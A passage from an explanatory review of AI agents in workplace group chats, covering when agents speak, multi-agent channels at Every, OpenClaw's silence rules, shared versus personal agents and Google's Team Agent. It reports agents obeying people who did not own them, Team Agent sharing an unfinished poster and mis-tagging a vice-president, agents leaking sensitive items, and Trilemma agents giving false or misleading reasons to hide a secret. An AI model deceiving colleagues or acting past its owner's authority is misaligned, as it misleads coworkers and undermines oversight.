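score = (p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 2 + p₃ × 3 + p₄ × 4 + p₅ × 5) × 1.02^s

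Here p₁ is the probability of a rating of 1, and so on, and s is the number of steps since the agent last spoke. The last factor increases with s, on the assumption that the longer people have been quiet, the more they want to take part.

Finally, the program decides whether to speak. A model classifies the turn as the agent's, open, or somebody else's. If the turn is the agent's, the agent expresses its highest-scoring thought. If the turn is open, the agent does so only if that thought reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it may still post a quick reaction, with a probability that the developer sets. If the turn is somebody else's, the agent speaks only if a thought reaches a separate threshold for interrupting.

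### An example with scores

This example uses the version of the Harlow story in which Jin replaced the slides that morning and Owen has not noticed. Owen has just told Marta that the slides still show the old prices. The example assumes that the assistant last spoke two messages ago and that its model classifies the turn as open. The numbers below are invented, except for the threshold and the constants in the formulas.

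The assistant's memory includes the fact that Jin uploaded new slides at 9:40. This memory has a similarity of 0.62 to Owen's words and 0.70 to the interpretation, "Owen believes the slides are out of date." It has a weight of 1, and the program last used it three steps ago, so its saliency is 0.70 × 0.95³, or 0.60. The program retrieves it because that is above the threshold of 0.3. The model then writes three thoughts.

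| Thought | Probabilities of the ratings | Average rating | Score after two steps of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin replaced the slides this morning | 5: 50%, 4: 40%, 3: 10% | 4.4 | 4.58 |
| I could offer to update the slides | 4: 20%, 3: 50%, 2: 30% | 2.9 | 3.02 |
| Thank Owen for checking | 3: 10%, 2: 60%, 1: 30% | 1.8 | 1.87 |

The most reserved agent that Liu and colleagues tested had a threshold of 4.09. With that setting, the assistant would post the correction and none of its other thoughts. If Jin had not touched the slides, it would have had no correction to post and would have stayed silent, as the team would want.

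The silence factor could spoil this in a busy channel. If each message counts as one step, the score for the unwanted offer to update the slides would pass 4.09 after 18 messages without a contribution from the assistant. After 35 messages, the factor doubles every score. In a channel with 200 messages a day, an assistant that was right to stay quiet all morning could post almost anything by midday. The factor makes sense for a friend in a casual chat, whose long silence might seem odd, but in a work channel a long silence usually means that nobody needed the assistant.

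### How people rated Inner Thoughts

Liu and colleagues compared Inner Thoughts with next-speaker prediction in 100 simulated casual conversations, 50 for each method. Each conversation had four AI participants and 15 turns. Ten people each watched five pairs of conversations and preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time. They also rated it higher on all seven survey scales, with the clearest difference on whether turns were appropriate.

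The comparison does not isolate timing, because the two systems also generated their messages differently. The baseline wrote from a fixed description of its character, while Inner Thoughts wrote from thoughts that developed with the conversation. Raters complained that the baseline's characters ignored questions and talked past each other, which is partly a problem with content. Every participant was an AI and every conversation ran for 15 turns, so raters could judge who spoke but had little chance to notice when nobody needed to speak.

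A smaller study put the agent into Slack as a bot called Swimmy. Six pairs of people each had three ten-minute chats with it about hobbies, travel and weekends, with a different setting each time. The "non-stop chatter" often posted quick reactions when it had no better thought to express. The "active contributor" did so less often, and a considered thought needed a score of 3.59 to be expressed. The "selective participant" never did so, and its threshold for considered thoughts was 4.09.

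Six of the 12 people liked the active contributor best, four preferred the chatter and two preferred the selective participant. Seven liked the selective participant least because they found it passive and uninterested, though some also found the chatter overwhelming.

This looks like the reverse of the first Koala study, where most people wanted the agent to wait until called. But Swimmy's users were two people making small talk, who had to do more to keep the conversation going when it was silent. Koala's messages got in the way of three colleagues trying to type ideas within three minutes. A work channel can resemble either situation at different times of day, which suggests that no single threshold will suit it. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error and proposed learning them from users' feedback instead.

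### Deciding before writing: Time to Talk

Koala and Inner Thoughts both write first and then judge whether the result is worth posting. The agent in *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) decides before it writes. Its scheduler reads the chat and outputs either "wait" or "send", and its generator writes a message only after a "send". Both components ran on Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that Nama and colleagues later trained to choose between speaking and silence.

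In a conversation with n participants, the scheduler's prompt encourages the agent to speak if it has sent less than 1/n of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. After writing a message, the agent waits about one second per word to imitate typing.

In tests, the agent played Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to outlast the other players, who discuss their suspicions and vote people out. Timing matters because talking too much or too little can look suspicious. In 21 games with 64 human players, the agent sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.54 for a human, and won about as often as people did.

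Everyone knew that one player was an AI, and after each game the human players said which one they thought it was. They were right 59.6% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right about one time in seven, since games averaged about eight players. The AI's wording probably gave it away more than its timing did. Its messages averaged 10.7 words to the humans' 4.2, and a simple classifier could tell its messages from theirs almost perfectly. Once players knew which one it was, they rated its timing at 3.19 out of 5 and its resemblance to a human at 2.63.

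Deciding first saves computation, because the agent writes nothing when it stays silent. But the scheduler has to decide before there is a candidate message to evaluate. In the Harlow example, it would have to choose "send" before the model had written down that Jin had replaced the slides, based only on a chat in which Owen had already answered the question.

The 1/n rule would also work badly in a workplace. If five people and an assistant share a channel with 200 messages a day, the prompt would push the assistant to write about 33 of them, although perhaps 10 messages warrant a reply from it. Mafia players need to speak about equally often, but how much an assistant speaks in a work channel should depend on what people need from it. Eckhaus and colleagues suggested trying the reverse order, in which the generator writes a candidate message and the scheduler decides whether to send it.

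### The Werewolf study of October 2026

Tanaka and colleagues took up that suggestion by adapting Inner Thoughts to Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. Players in the game lie and may speak only four times a day. The study used GPT-5.6 Luna, a far newer model than those in the 2025 studies. The model rated each thought on whether it was relevant, natural and well timed, and on whether it would help the player's side or give away a secret.

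The baseline kept the step that classifies whose turn it is but dropped the scored thoughts. It always spoke when addressed, never when the turn belonged to another player, and 30% of the time when the turn was open. Ten people each watched replays of six games between AI players, three for each system. The adapted Inner Thoughts averaged higher ratings on all six scales, including 3.9 against 3.3 out of 7 for appropriate timing, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Three people said Inner Thoughts seemed more natural and human-like, four chose the baseline and three called it a tie.

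This result is much weaker than the 82% in the original study, and the game explains only part of the difference. Tanaka and colleagues' baseline could recognise when a player had been addressed, which made it harder to beat. They also averaged each person's ratings before testing for significance, whereas Liu and colleagues appear to have treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which makes significant results easier to get. With only ten viewers, the new study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, so it does not show that scoring thoughts is useless.

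The most common complaint about the new system was that players did not answer questions put to them. Its rules required it to always answer such questions, but each trigger took five model calls, compared with two for the baseline, and the delay probably made some answers come too late. In one game, the system started writing a message for a player called George after a silence. Before it finished, another player asked George to justify an accusation. George's message appeared 0.2 seconds after the question and did not address it, so George appeared to be ignoring the question.

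People also type at the same time as each other, but they can see the new message and change what they are writing. An agent could similarly check the chat once more before it posts. Tanaka and colleagues proposed skipping some of the steps for questions addressed to the agent.

In the published game, George's thoughts included some rated 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, all close to the 4.0 threshold for speaking on an open turn. If most thoughts score this close to the threshold, slightly higher or lower ratings could make an agent much more talkative or much quieter. A company that replaced the model behind such an assistant would therefore have to reset the threshold.

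### What brainstorms and games leave out

All of these experiments were short. The six groups in the first Koala study spent 18 minutes in total with its proactive version, and Swimmy's users had half an hour each. People can find an agent annoying in that time, but the experiments can't show whether they would mute it in the second week or get used to it and start relying on it.

The participants were also all paying attention to the same conversation. In a work channel, most members are doing something else when a message arrives, and an unwanted reply may disturb people who were not part of the discussion. The groups of two or three who had come to chat included no such people, and the raters who watched finished conversations had no work of their own for the agents to interrupt.

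Speaking was more welcome in these tasks than it usually is at work. Almost any relevant idea is acceptable in a brainstorm, and a Mafia player who says nothing arouses suspicion. An agent could therefore do well in both settings and still reply far too often in a channel where one message in twenty needs a reply. Mafia also rewards an agent for passing as a person, which an assistant with an "APP" label beside its name doesn't need to do.

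Houde and colleagues deliberately chose topics that required no particular job or expertise. This made the groups comparable, but it also meant Koala needed to know almost nothing about the organisation. Koala could still interrupt people or repeat their ideas, but it had no occasion to make mistakes about a team's work, such as offering to fix slides that Jin had already promised for Friday.

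## Every: a company where each employee brought an agent into the group chat

Koala and Inner Thoughts were single agents in experiments that lasted minutes. In 2026, Every, a media company that also makes AI software, brought several agents into its staff's work channels, each belonging to a different employee.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs an AI assistant continuously on its owner's computer and connects it to Slack, Discord, email and other applications. The assistant can act without being asked. According to Every's *Five AI Agents Walk Into a Group Chat*, published in February, half the team had an agent within days of a burst of publicity for agents of this kind. The company set up a Discord channel called #claws-only, where agents and people could talk. Dan Shipper, the chief executive, had an agent called R2-C2; Brandon Gell, the chief operating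 officer, had Zosia; Katie Parrott, a writer, had Margot; and Austin Tedesco, the head of growth, had Montaigne.

### What the agents did, and why each had an owner

Gell had built Zosia for household chores such as ordering groceries and paying the nanny. One morning Gell asked Zosia to call during the 28-minute walk to the office and go through the day's email. By the time Gell arrived, Zosia had carried out every instruction. At work, colleagues took bug reports and feature requests for Proof, Every's document editor, to R2-C2 instead of Shipper. R2-C2 helped set priorities and often wrote the code itself. Montaigne answered questions about growth and revenue.

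In Every's *Transcript* of an April episode of the company's podcast, Shipper, Gell and Willie Williams, the head of platform, argued for personal agents because they pick up their owners' specialities and habits through daily use. For example, an agent whose owner liked breathing exercises recommended some to Pip, another agent, which kept hitting an error. A more useful effect of ownership was that colleagues trusted Montaigne's revenue figures because Tedesco stood behind them. Shipper also felt responsible when R2-C2 made a mistake in public, and he did not think anyone could feel that way about a general assistant that belongs to everybody.

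At Every, anyone could give instructions to anyone else's agent, but only in channels and group conversations. Only the owner could message an agent privately, because a colleague might otherwise use it to get the owner's information without the owner noticing. The shared conversations also let people learn what an agent could do by watching others use it.

### Two reminders and a reply from the wrong agent

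The agents soon began duplicating each other's work and answering each other's messages. Gell asked in the channel for a system for how agents should behave in different channels, and within minutes Margot and Zosia had each written a full specification, unaware of the other's work. When Shipper asked one agent to set a reminder, two did, and when Gell addressed a message to Zosia, Margot replied.

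Every traced that last mistake to the way Discord handles mentions. People see a name after the @ sign, but Discord passes the mention to software as a number. The mentioned agent can tell that it should respond, but the others can't match the number to anyone, so Margot couldn't tell that the message was for Zosia. Every added code that turns the mention into plain text so that all the agents can read the name.

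Margot's reply may have been a reasonable decision based on bad information. An agent that reads a request with no recognisable addressee has some reason to think its reply is wanted. Once it can read Zosia's name, the chance that its reply is wanted drops to almost nothing, even though the model's judgement hasn't changed. Flowgent's agents had a similar problem, since they saw colleagues as ID codes. Koala's check for other people's names would also have failed in Every's channel, because there was no name to find.

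The same fault may explain the second reminder, although Every did not trace that case separately or count how often agents answered each other's messages before and after the fix. The fault can't explain the two specifications, because Gell had given that task to the whole channel and either agent was free to take it. Neither agent could see that the other was writing. They needed a way to claim the task, such as posting a short message before starting, and to check the channel for a claim from the other.

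The agents also had trouble telling whose instructions to follow. When Gell told all of them to update their operating rules, the ones that belonged to other people complied too. Gell called this "kind of a violation". The agents then drafted a procedure requiring each to ask its owner before adopting a new rule.

### When agents answer agents

When the settings were slightly wrong, agents sometimes kept replying to each other until a person told them to stop because they were "burning millions of tokens". Shipper compared this to ants that follow each other's scent trails in a circle until they die.

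Agents can keep an exchange going among themselves even if each replies to only a small share of the messages. Suppose a channel has n agents, and each replies to another agent's message with probability q. Each message then draws (n − 1)q replies on average. The exchange tends to die out if this number is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1. Five agents reach 1 if each replies to a quarter of the others' messages, and ten agents reach it at about 11%. The programmer who filled a Slack workspace with invented colleagues avoided the problem by capping the number of consecutive bot messages.

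Extra agents also add unwanted replies to people's messages. In the imaginary channel of 200 messages a day, ten agents that each wrongly answered 1% of the messages needing no reply would post 19 unwanted replies a day in total, as many as one agent with a 10% error rate.

Shipper blamed the models' training, which prepares them for conversations between two people. Every had told its agents to contribute only when they had something useful to add, but Gell admitted that they were "not great at following that". Gell thought that having a second AI review each draft and block the unhelpful ones would work but be expensive, and expected better models to make it unnecessary.

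### OpenClaw's rules for group chats

OpenClaw supplies written rules for these situations in its *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions that the model receives when a session starts. Owners can edit the file.

| Respond when | Stay silent when |
|---|---|
| Somebody mentions you or asks you directly | People are chatting casually |
| You can add clear value | Somebody has already answered |
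| Humour fits | You would only say "yeah" or "nice" |
| You can correct important misinformation | The conversation flows without you |
| Somebody has asked for a summary | A reply would interrupt it |

The agent should also send one thoughtful reply instead of several fragments, and add at most one emoji reaction per message. A separate rule keeps its long-term memory file out of group chats, which protects the owner's privacy but leaves the agent with less information when it decides whether to speak.

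Rules like these can allow a model to stay silent, and some also set conditions it can check. In the Harlow example, Owen has already answered Marta, so the agent has an obvious reason to keep quiet. "Clear value" is much harder to check, because an agent could claim it for any relevant reply, including an offer to update the slides.

The template has no rule about messages meant for somebody else. ClawHub's *Slack Etiquette*, a set of instructions that OpenClaw users can install, tells agents to ignore such messages unless the matter is critical. It also tells them to acknowledge longer jobs with an emoji and a short note before starting, which might have prevented the duplicate specification if the other agent had looked. But a rule about addressees would not have helped Margot while it saw only a number.

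### How an agent says nothing

An agent that decides to stay silent needs a way to do so, because the harness (the software around the model) normally posts the model's final text in the channel. One solution is to reserve a piece of text that tells the harness to post nothing. In OpenClaw's *Messages*, that text is `NO_REPLY`. It works only if it is the model's entire final output, regardless of capitalisation or surrounding spaces. If the model adds a full stop or quotation marks, the harness posts the output in the channel.

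An agent can't safely stay silent by writing nothing. Where a reply is expected, the harness treats empty output as a failure, tries to recover an answer, and may eventually post a notice that none came back.

The marker for staying silent has also changed. *docs: add group chat guidance*, the code change that introduced the group-chat rules, told agents to use `HEARTBEAT_OK`. That no longer works, and OpenClaw's *Groups* tells users to replace it in their own instructions. ClawHub's *Group Chats*, an installable copy of the older rules, still has the old marker, so an agent that follows it could correctly decide to stay silent but fail to do so.

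OpenClaw's default settings avoid most of these difficulties by requiring a mention. The harness stores other messages as context without prompting the model to reply. If the owner turns the requirement off, the harness treats each message as a request that normally needs an answer. When it also supplies earlier messages, it labels the newest one with an instruction to respond. This conflicts with the etiquette guidance, which permits silence.

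For channels where an agent should read everything, OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* recommends a different setup. Messages that don't mention the agent reach it as background, its final text stays private, and it can post only by calling a separate tool. The harness therefore keeps the agent silent by default, an approach the makers of the coding agent Devin also took for Slack. A formatting mistake then results in no message instead of a stray one. The disadvantage is that a model may write a useful answer but fail to call the tool, so the person who needed the answer never sees it.

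### Why Every gave up one agent per person

In May, weeks after the enthusiastic podcast, Every (2026) wrote in *We Gave Every Employee an AI Agent* that giving each employee an assistant had been "the wrong starting point". By then the company was also selling hosted OpenClaw agents under the name Plus One. The next version would be shared agents with defined jobs.

The announcement began with Zosia, which had been silent in a Slack channel for months, posting its opinions on a competitor's marketing strategy without being asked. When somebody asked why, it replied that it was "inevitable, apparently". But many of the other complaints were about agents that did too little. They told people they weren't connected to an application when they were, or answered requests with "Terminated" or a yawning emoji. Every's statement in February that "every failure so far has been an agent doing too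 much" was no longer true.

Every switched from personal to shared agents more to reduce maintenance and repeated work than to stop over-responding. OpenClaw's frequent updates fixed some faults and caused others, and when an agent broke, its owner had to repair it. Some employees enjoyed that, but many wanted the help without the maintenance. Every also expected that one person could improve a shared analytics agent for the whole team, whereas with personal agents somebody had to make the same improvement ten times. And when an employee left, the company would lose whatever their personal agent had learned.

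A personal agent also learns mostly about one person's work. If Jin has replaced the Harlow slides and told only Jin's own agent, Owen's agent will repeat Owen's mistake. A shared agent that worked with both of them could correct the mistake, unless Jin's information was private.

Every had not settled how many shared agents a department needs, who should maintain them, or how they should behave in Slack to avoid being intrusive. Sharing agents reduces the number that might answer a message, but each one still has to decide whether to speak. The company also had a new version of its product to promote, but its account of the first version's problems is fairly credible because it was admitting that its own staff had found that version frustrating.

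### Soapbox started with a shared agent

Soapbox, which makes open-source software for online communities, started with one shared agent rather than one per employee. In *Buzz made me rethink how teams use agents*, Ross recalled in July 2026 that the team first put an OpenClaw agent, Quilly, into its Signal group chat. Everyone used Quilly with the same memory, settings and login details. The team liked it at first, but when Quilly did something, nobody could tell which person was responsible. Anyone who wanted it to work differently had to change the settings for the whole company.

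Employees then built their own agents. Derek Ross, who wrote the account, had one called Centauri, and colleagues knew that anything it signed came from him. Sharing an agent was still awkward. A colleague known as MK had one that anyone could use to report software problems, but it filed the reports under MK's name. Ross disliked submitting work as somebody else, so he built another agent to report problems.

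Buzz, a workplace chat program from Block, gives each agent its own identity and signs its actions. After trying it, Ross proposed that Soapbox use shared agents alongside personal ones. Personal agents would work under their owners' names, while shared agents would be available to everyone at all hours, with one named person responsible for each. An agent whose work needed its owner's approval would wait until the owner was there. Parts of this were still only planned, and Soapbox's business-intelligence agent, for instance, still answered through a shared OpenClaw login. Ross was also promoting Soapbox's own app for Buzz.

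The two companies moved in opposite directions because they started with different problems. Every wanted to spare employees from maintaining personal agents, and Soapbox wanted to know who was responsible for what a shared agent did. A shared agent with a defined job and a named maintainer would partly solve both problems. Claude Tag takes another approach, with one shared identity for everyone in a channel.

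### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in simulated tasks. In one, a single agent called the coordinator received every user's request. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The paper also tested separate agents that could not send messages.

They used 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In every setting, users' requests competed for something limited, but a sensible compromise was possible. In one setting, researchers shared a budget for AI computing. In another, programmers needed fixes merged before a deadline, and in a third, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic. In the fourth, assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one person had a special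 request, such as ordering only a side dish.

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: agent per user | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: agent per user | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
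| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.2% | 84.6% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| Group meals and trips | Special request honoured | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

The coordinator did better in every row. Communication helped separate agents a great deal with the computing budget, where agents that could not send messages achieved 7% and 2% of the possible value. But across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's agents succeeded more often without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), though even without messages they could read shared patient notes.

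Separate agents often failed because no agent took charge. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At Every, two agents had rushed to do the same job. Both can happen when a task is assigned to the group rather than to a particular agent. With four or eight users, the Claude teams outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable work first. A company could therefore keep personal agents and add one to direct them.

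Agents also did worse when they lacked information. In the group meals and trips, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when they had it in context by then, compared with 19–36% when they didn't. As with the unreadable mention at Every, the information existed but the agent making the decision did not have it. In the clinic, by contrast, when the facts came over several calls and Opus 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.

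These results support Every's choice for jobs that draw on a shared budget or calendar. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because the study did not test agents in a channel full of people or count unwanted replies. The coordinator it tested could also see every user's request, which a company may not want when some requests contain confidential information.

Paliskara and colleagues also gave the assistants in the group tasks written rules, such as not ordering until everyone had chosen something and not changing another person's items without permission from that person's assistant. With the rules, the share of special requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinator's 88% and 75%. The assistants kept breaking the rules. When they changed another user's items against a special request, more than 90% of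 those changes came before any message from that user's assistant.

Enforcing a rule in software seems to have worked better. The researchers took runs that had failed without the house rules and repeated them with a check that refused an order while the agent had unread messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of runs, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without the check. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%.

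In the clinic, instructions alone were enough to raise Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers told each agent to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions covered the agents' exact mistakes and what to do instead, so they were far more specific than advice to speak when they can add clear value.

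## Google's Team Agent: what a capable agent did not know about its workplace

Margot answered a message meant for Zosia because it could not read Zosia's name, and a code change fixed that. Team Agent, a shared agent that Google tested with its own staff in 2026, made mistakes that were harder to fix. It could read the team's documents and conversations, but it did not know which documents still applied, who did which work, what people were ready to share, or whether colleagues were arguing or thinking aloud.

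Researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind published a study of the agent in September 2026. The agent had given more than 11,000 responses in more than 20 teams over five months. That averages roughly five responses per team per day, assuming 20 teams and about 108 working days. Some teams probably had the agent for much less than five months and so got more responses per day while using it. Even so, the total is modest for a busy chat, and complaints about spam may have come from a few channels where the agent was far more active than average.

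### What Team Agent could see and do

Team Agent worked in a team's chat. It could also read files in the team's shared folder, create and comment on documents, and tag people in bug reports. It kept a memory of what it learned. A team could add it to several chats, such as one for its leads and one for everybody, and it used the same memory in all of them.

The agent's developers wanted it to be as autonomous as possible, so it acted without waiting for someone to mention it. It reacted to messages with emoji, suggested meetings, pointed out problems in documents and privately told people when their work had drifted from the plan. It also commented on people's language, as part of a coaching function meant to keep the team's communication healthy.

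Private messages were supposed to be opt-in, and the agent could send them only to people on a list the team controlled. But one participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The researchers pointed out that such a list depends on how an administrator fills it in and explains it to colleagues. An administrator can therefore consent for people who are never told they have a choice.

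### Who described the agent

The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July, for 45 minutes on average. They chose both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, and asked each for one occasion when it had helped and one when it had done harm. This is a good way to find out what kinds of mistakes an agent makes, but it cannot show how common they are, because the researchers asked everyone for an example and did not check people's memories against chat logs.

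Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and the others were research scientists and programme or product managers. Eight had used the agent for a month or less, so part of what they described was a first impression. All 17 worked for one company, where staff are used to trying new AI, and in teams that had adopted the agent. A team that turned it down might have had stronger objections.

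Some of the study's authors had helped develop the agent. The three who did the interviews had not, and they promised participants that the developers would not see raw data with names attached. The developers' involvement may have softened the findings, but not by much, since the published account describes many things that went wrong.

### Old notes and unfinished versions

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. It cited stale or speculative notes in discussions, and one participant recalled it talking about them "like it's the law of the land". When two versions of a document differed, it took the difference for a mistake. One morning, a team found notifications for a series of comments saying that things were wrong or needed updating. The developers stopped work to look, and found that the agent had been comparing successive drafts.

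It also wrote up informal brainstorming as documents that, according to another participant, nobody ever opened. An agent that gives every file equal weight could later cite its own write-up of a passing idea as the team's plan.

Access to the files did not prevent these mistakes because a file's text and date often don't show whether the team uses it. Suppose the Harlow folder contains two sets of slides with different prices. The newer set may be Jin's replacement or a proposal the team rejected. Marta, Owen and Jin know which it is, so they have no reason to write it on the slides.

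An agent could still infer some of this from indirect clues, such as whether people have linked to a file recently or whether its owner has stopped editing it. If the clues conflict, it could ask the owner in a private message, which would interrupt only one person. Team Agent did not recognise that it had a question to ask, and its comments interrupted a whole group of developers.

### A vice-president in 16 bug reports

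The agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It had found a senior person connected with the team and treated that person as somebody who fixes bugs. Like a mention, a tag indicates who should respond, so each one assigned the vice-president a task that belonged to somebody else. The tags could also mislead engineers into thinking the bugs had been escalated.

The records might have helped here. An organisation chart lists the vice-president, but the history of past bugs would probably have shown that other people fixed them. The agent needed to check who had done this kind of work before and give that more weight than anyone's position on the chart.

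The agent's own position in the team was also unclear. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. At Every, each agent had an owner with the final say, although the agents did not always follow that rule. A shared agent has no such owner unless the team appoints one.

### The poster that was not ready

One participant had a half-finished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster.

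The agent broke the poster maker's unspoken rule about when colleagues should see the work, though it broke no access rule, since everybody in the team could already open the folder. The reply contained a strong hint, because people say they can't wait to show something only if they have not shown it yet. The agent lacked information about the poster, but a better reader could have drawn this simple conclusion from the reply alone and avoided the mistake.

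Privacy researchers describe this problem using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. Under this idea, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. It may be appropriate for the personnel department to know that an employee has a medical appointment at ten, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy.

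*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make such distinctions in simulated office tasks. An agent retrieved material that a recipient needed, along with related material that the recipient should not get, and then wrote to the recipient on an employee's behalf. The nine models, mostly from 2025, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16% to 51% of cases. Models that passed on more of the needed material also tended to leak more (correlation 0.40). Leaks were more common in reports to superiors than in messages from managers to staff. Grok-3, which leaked most, tended to send internal drafts to outsiders, a more serious version of what happened to the poster.

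These models are old by now, and more capable ones may be more discreet, although Fu and colleagues found that making models larger and having them reason for longer did not solve the problem, and that larger models sometimes leaked more. An agent that is better at finding relevant material has more opportunities to share something it shouldn't.

### Why walling off private chats made the agent less useful

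To protect people's privacy, Team Agent's developers separated its one-to-one conversations from its group chats in the software, so nothing a person told it privately could influence what it did in the group. Some participants found this made it less useful. One contrasted it with a good programme manager. People tell such a manager things in private that they would not write in a group chat, and the manager takes them into account when deciding what to do next, without repeating them.

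Participants also feared a risk that the wall did not address. An agent that served several group chats with one memory might repeat things from a small chat in a large one. One participant did not want what the agent had learned in a space of 20 people to reach a space of 1,500. Another used a leads-only chat for sensitive and half-formed plans, and wanted an agent that would know about them and use discretion.

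*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested how such protections affect the usefulness of AI systems shared by a team. Its 265 tasks included assigning work and deciding whether a patient could leave hospital. Every task could be solved without revealing anything improper, yet every design that reduced violations also made the system less useful. Giving each user a separate agent with separate data cut violations considerably, but largely because the agents shared less information of every kind. Adding memory made agents better at leaving out facts that should not affect a decision, but also let more facts reach people who should not have had them.

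Agents in these tests passed on improper information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly irrelevant. Team Agent's link fits this pattern, as it was directly relevant to a question about the poster. People find these judgments difficult too. When Gupta and colleagues asked human annotators who should be allowed to see a piece of information, the annotators agreed with the researchers' labels 80.6% of the time. One Team Agent user said that even engineers could not always tell what to share widely and what to keep within the team.

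A more flexible alternative to a wall is to record who was present when the agent learned something. Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposed this for personal agents. Each item in memory carries an audience A, the set of people who were in the conversation. If V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, the model receives the item only if

V ⊆ A,

which means that everyone present now must have been in the original audience. A summary made from several items gets only the people common to all of their audiences. Someone can widen an item's audience, but only by an explicit decision about that item. If the software can't establish who is present, it supplies only public information.

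In 10,000 artificial conversation histories, no forbidden item reached the model, whereas ordinary search by relevance supplied at least one in 82% of cases. The design guarantees this exclusion as long as the software identifies people correctly. Facts about other people also no longer took up places in the search results, and the share of relevant, permitted items that reached the top five was 30 percentage points higher than with ordinary search.

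The table applies the rule to a shared agent and compares the rule with keeping a separate memory for each conversation. It treats the members of a shared folder as the audience for its files.

| Situation | What people wanted | Separate memory for each conversation | Audience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone privately asks about a decision from the team chat | The agent uses it | Agent can't use it | Agent can use it |
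| A fact from a chat of 20 people is relevant in one of 1,500 | The agent keeps it back | Agent keeps it back | Agent keeps it back |
| A manager's private explanation should guide what the agent does in the group | The agent uses it without repeating it | Agent can't use it | Agent can't use it |
| An unfinished poster is in the team's folder | The agent keeps it back | Agent can share it | Agent can share it |

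The audience rule improves only the first case. It doesn't help with the poster, because everybody in the team belongs to the audience and Liu explicitly left norms within a single audience out of the design. It also doesn't help with the private explanation, because it controls what the model can read, and the model would have to read the explanation to act on it. The same choice arises with Claude Tag, which ties memory to channels.

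### Acting on a secret without telling it

The obvious way to make an assistant more like a good programme manager is to let it read private information and tell it to be discreet. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested this in a simulated Slack workspace, where four employees left their personal agents to divide up two tasks. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in private that they did not want to work with Bob, who had harassed them. Bob's skills tied him to one task, and either Alice or Carol had to join him. In a channel that Bob could read, other agents then asked Alice's and Carol's agents why they wanted the other task.

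Instructions strongly affected whether the agents revealed the secret. Among seven models whose weights anyone can download, 71% of the agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob when the instructions did not mention confidentiality. This fell to 29% with a general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters, and to 1% with a strong and specific one. Paliskara and colleagues' agents in the clinic also improved most when their instructions described the situation precisely.

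But the agents often failed to divide up the work, because neither Alice's agent nor Carol's would give way. Of 140 agents in the main experiment, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading explanations. Some claimed that their employee was better suited to the other task, although private messages showed the opposite. An agent that uses confidential knowledge in a group is likely to be asked for its reasons, and a programme manager would at least know how to decline to answer.

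Taraz and colleagues built the scenario so that no agent could do all three of being honest, keeping the secret and getting what its employee wanted, and they told the agents not to hand the decision back to a person. Most private knowledge at work is less sensitive. An agent in a real team could also leave such a decision to a manager, as Alice and Carol would probably want.

### A debate that needed no mediator

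Team Agent also misread what people were doing in conversation. One participant described colleagues adding different points of view to a discussion when the agent remarked that one person seemed to want to talk about A and the other about B. It asked whether they would like to meet, but they were happy to carry on in the chat.

Another participant explained that the offer was hard to ignore because it created a social obligation. Once the agent had proposed that two colleagues meet, they had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had asked for. Most unwanted replies take up a few seconds of attention, but this one also required a slightly awkward answer.

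But a third participant was pleased when the agent interrupted a long exchange with almost the same suggestion. In both cases, the agent could tell that people had been going back and forth for some time, but not whether they were making progress. Colleagues may have a long exchange because they have misunderstood each other or because they are working out a difficult problem, and the number and timing of the messages look much the same either way.

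The agent did better in a channel of 1,500 people where two users were doing most of the talking. It suggested that they move to a thread, and the participant who described this thought it had behaved very well. The agent did not need to know whether the discussion was useful, because every message was reaching everyone in the channel, nearly all of them uninvolved, and the two users could continue in a thread without losing anything.

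Jokes caused trouble for the same reason as debates. The agent took sarcasm literally, and once privately objected to the language of a joke.

### When a reaction looks like an offer of help

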